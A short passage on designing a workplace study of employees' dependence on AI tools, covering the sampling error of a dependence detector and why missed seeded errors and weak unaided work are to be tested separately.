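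Testing a detector on 60 dependent people gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If the detector flagged 48 of them, or 80%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. If only 1% of the staff were dependent, the sample would include just six such people, and the company would need a sample ten times as large to find 60.

The study should test for missed errors and poor unaided work separately, because the remedies differ. If Marek approved every seeded error but worked well on the day without AI, he would need a reason to read what he approves. A colleague who caught the errors by looking everything up, but could not finish a claim without AI, would need training.
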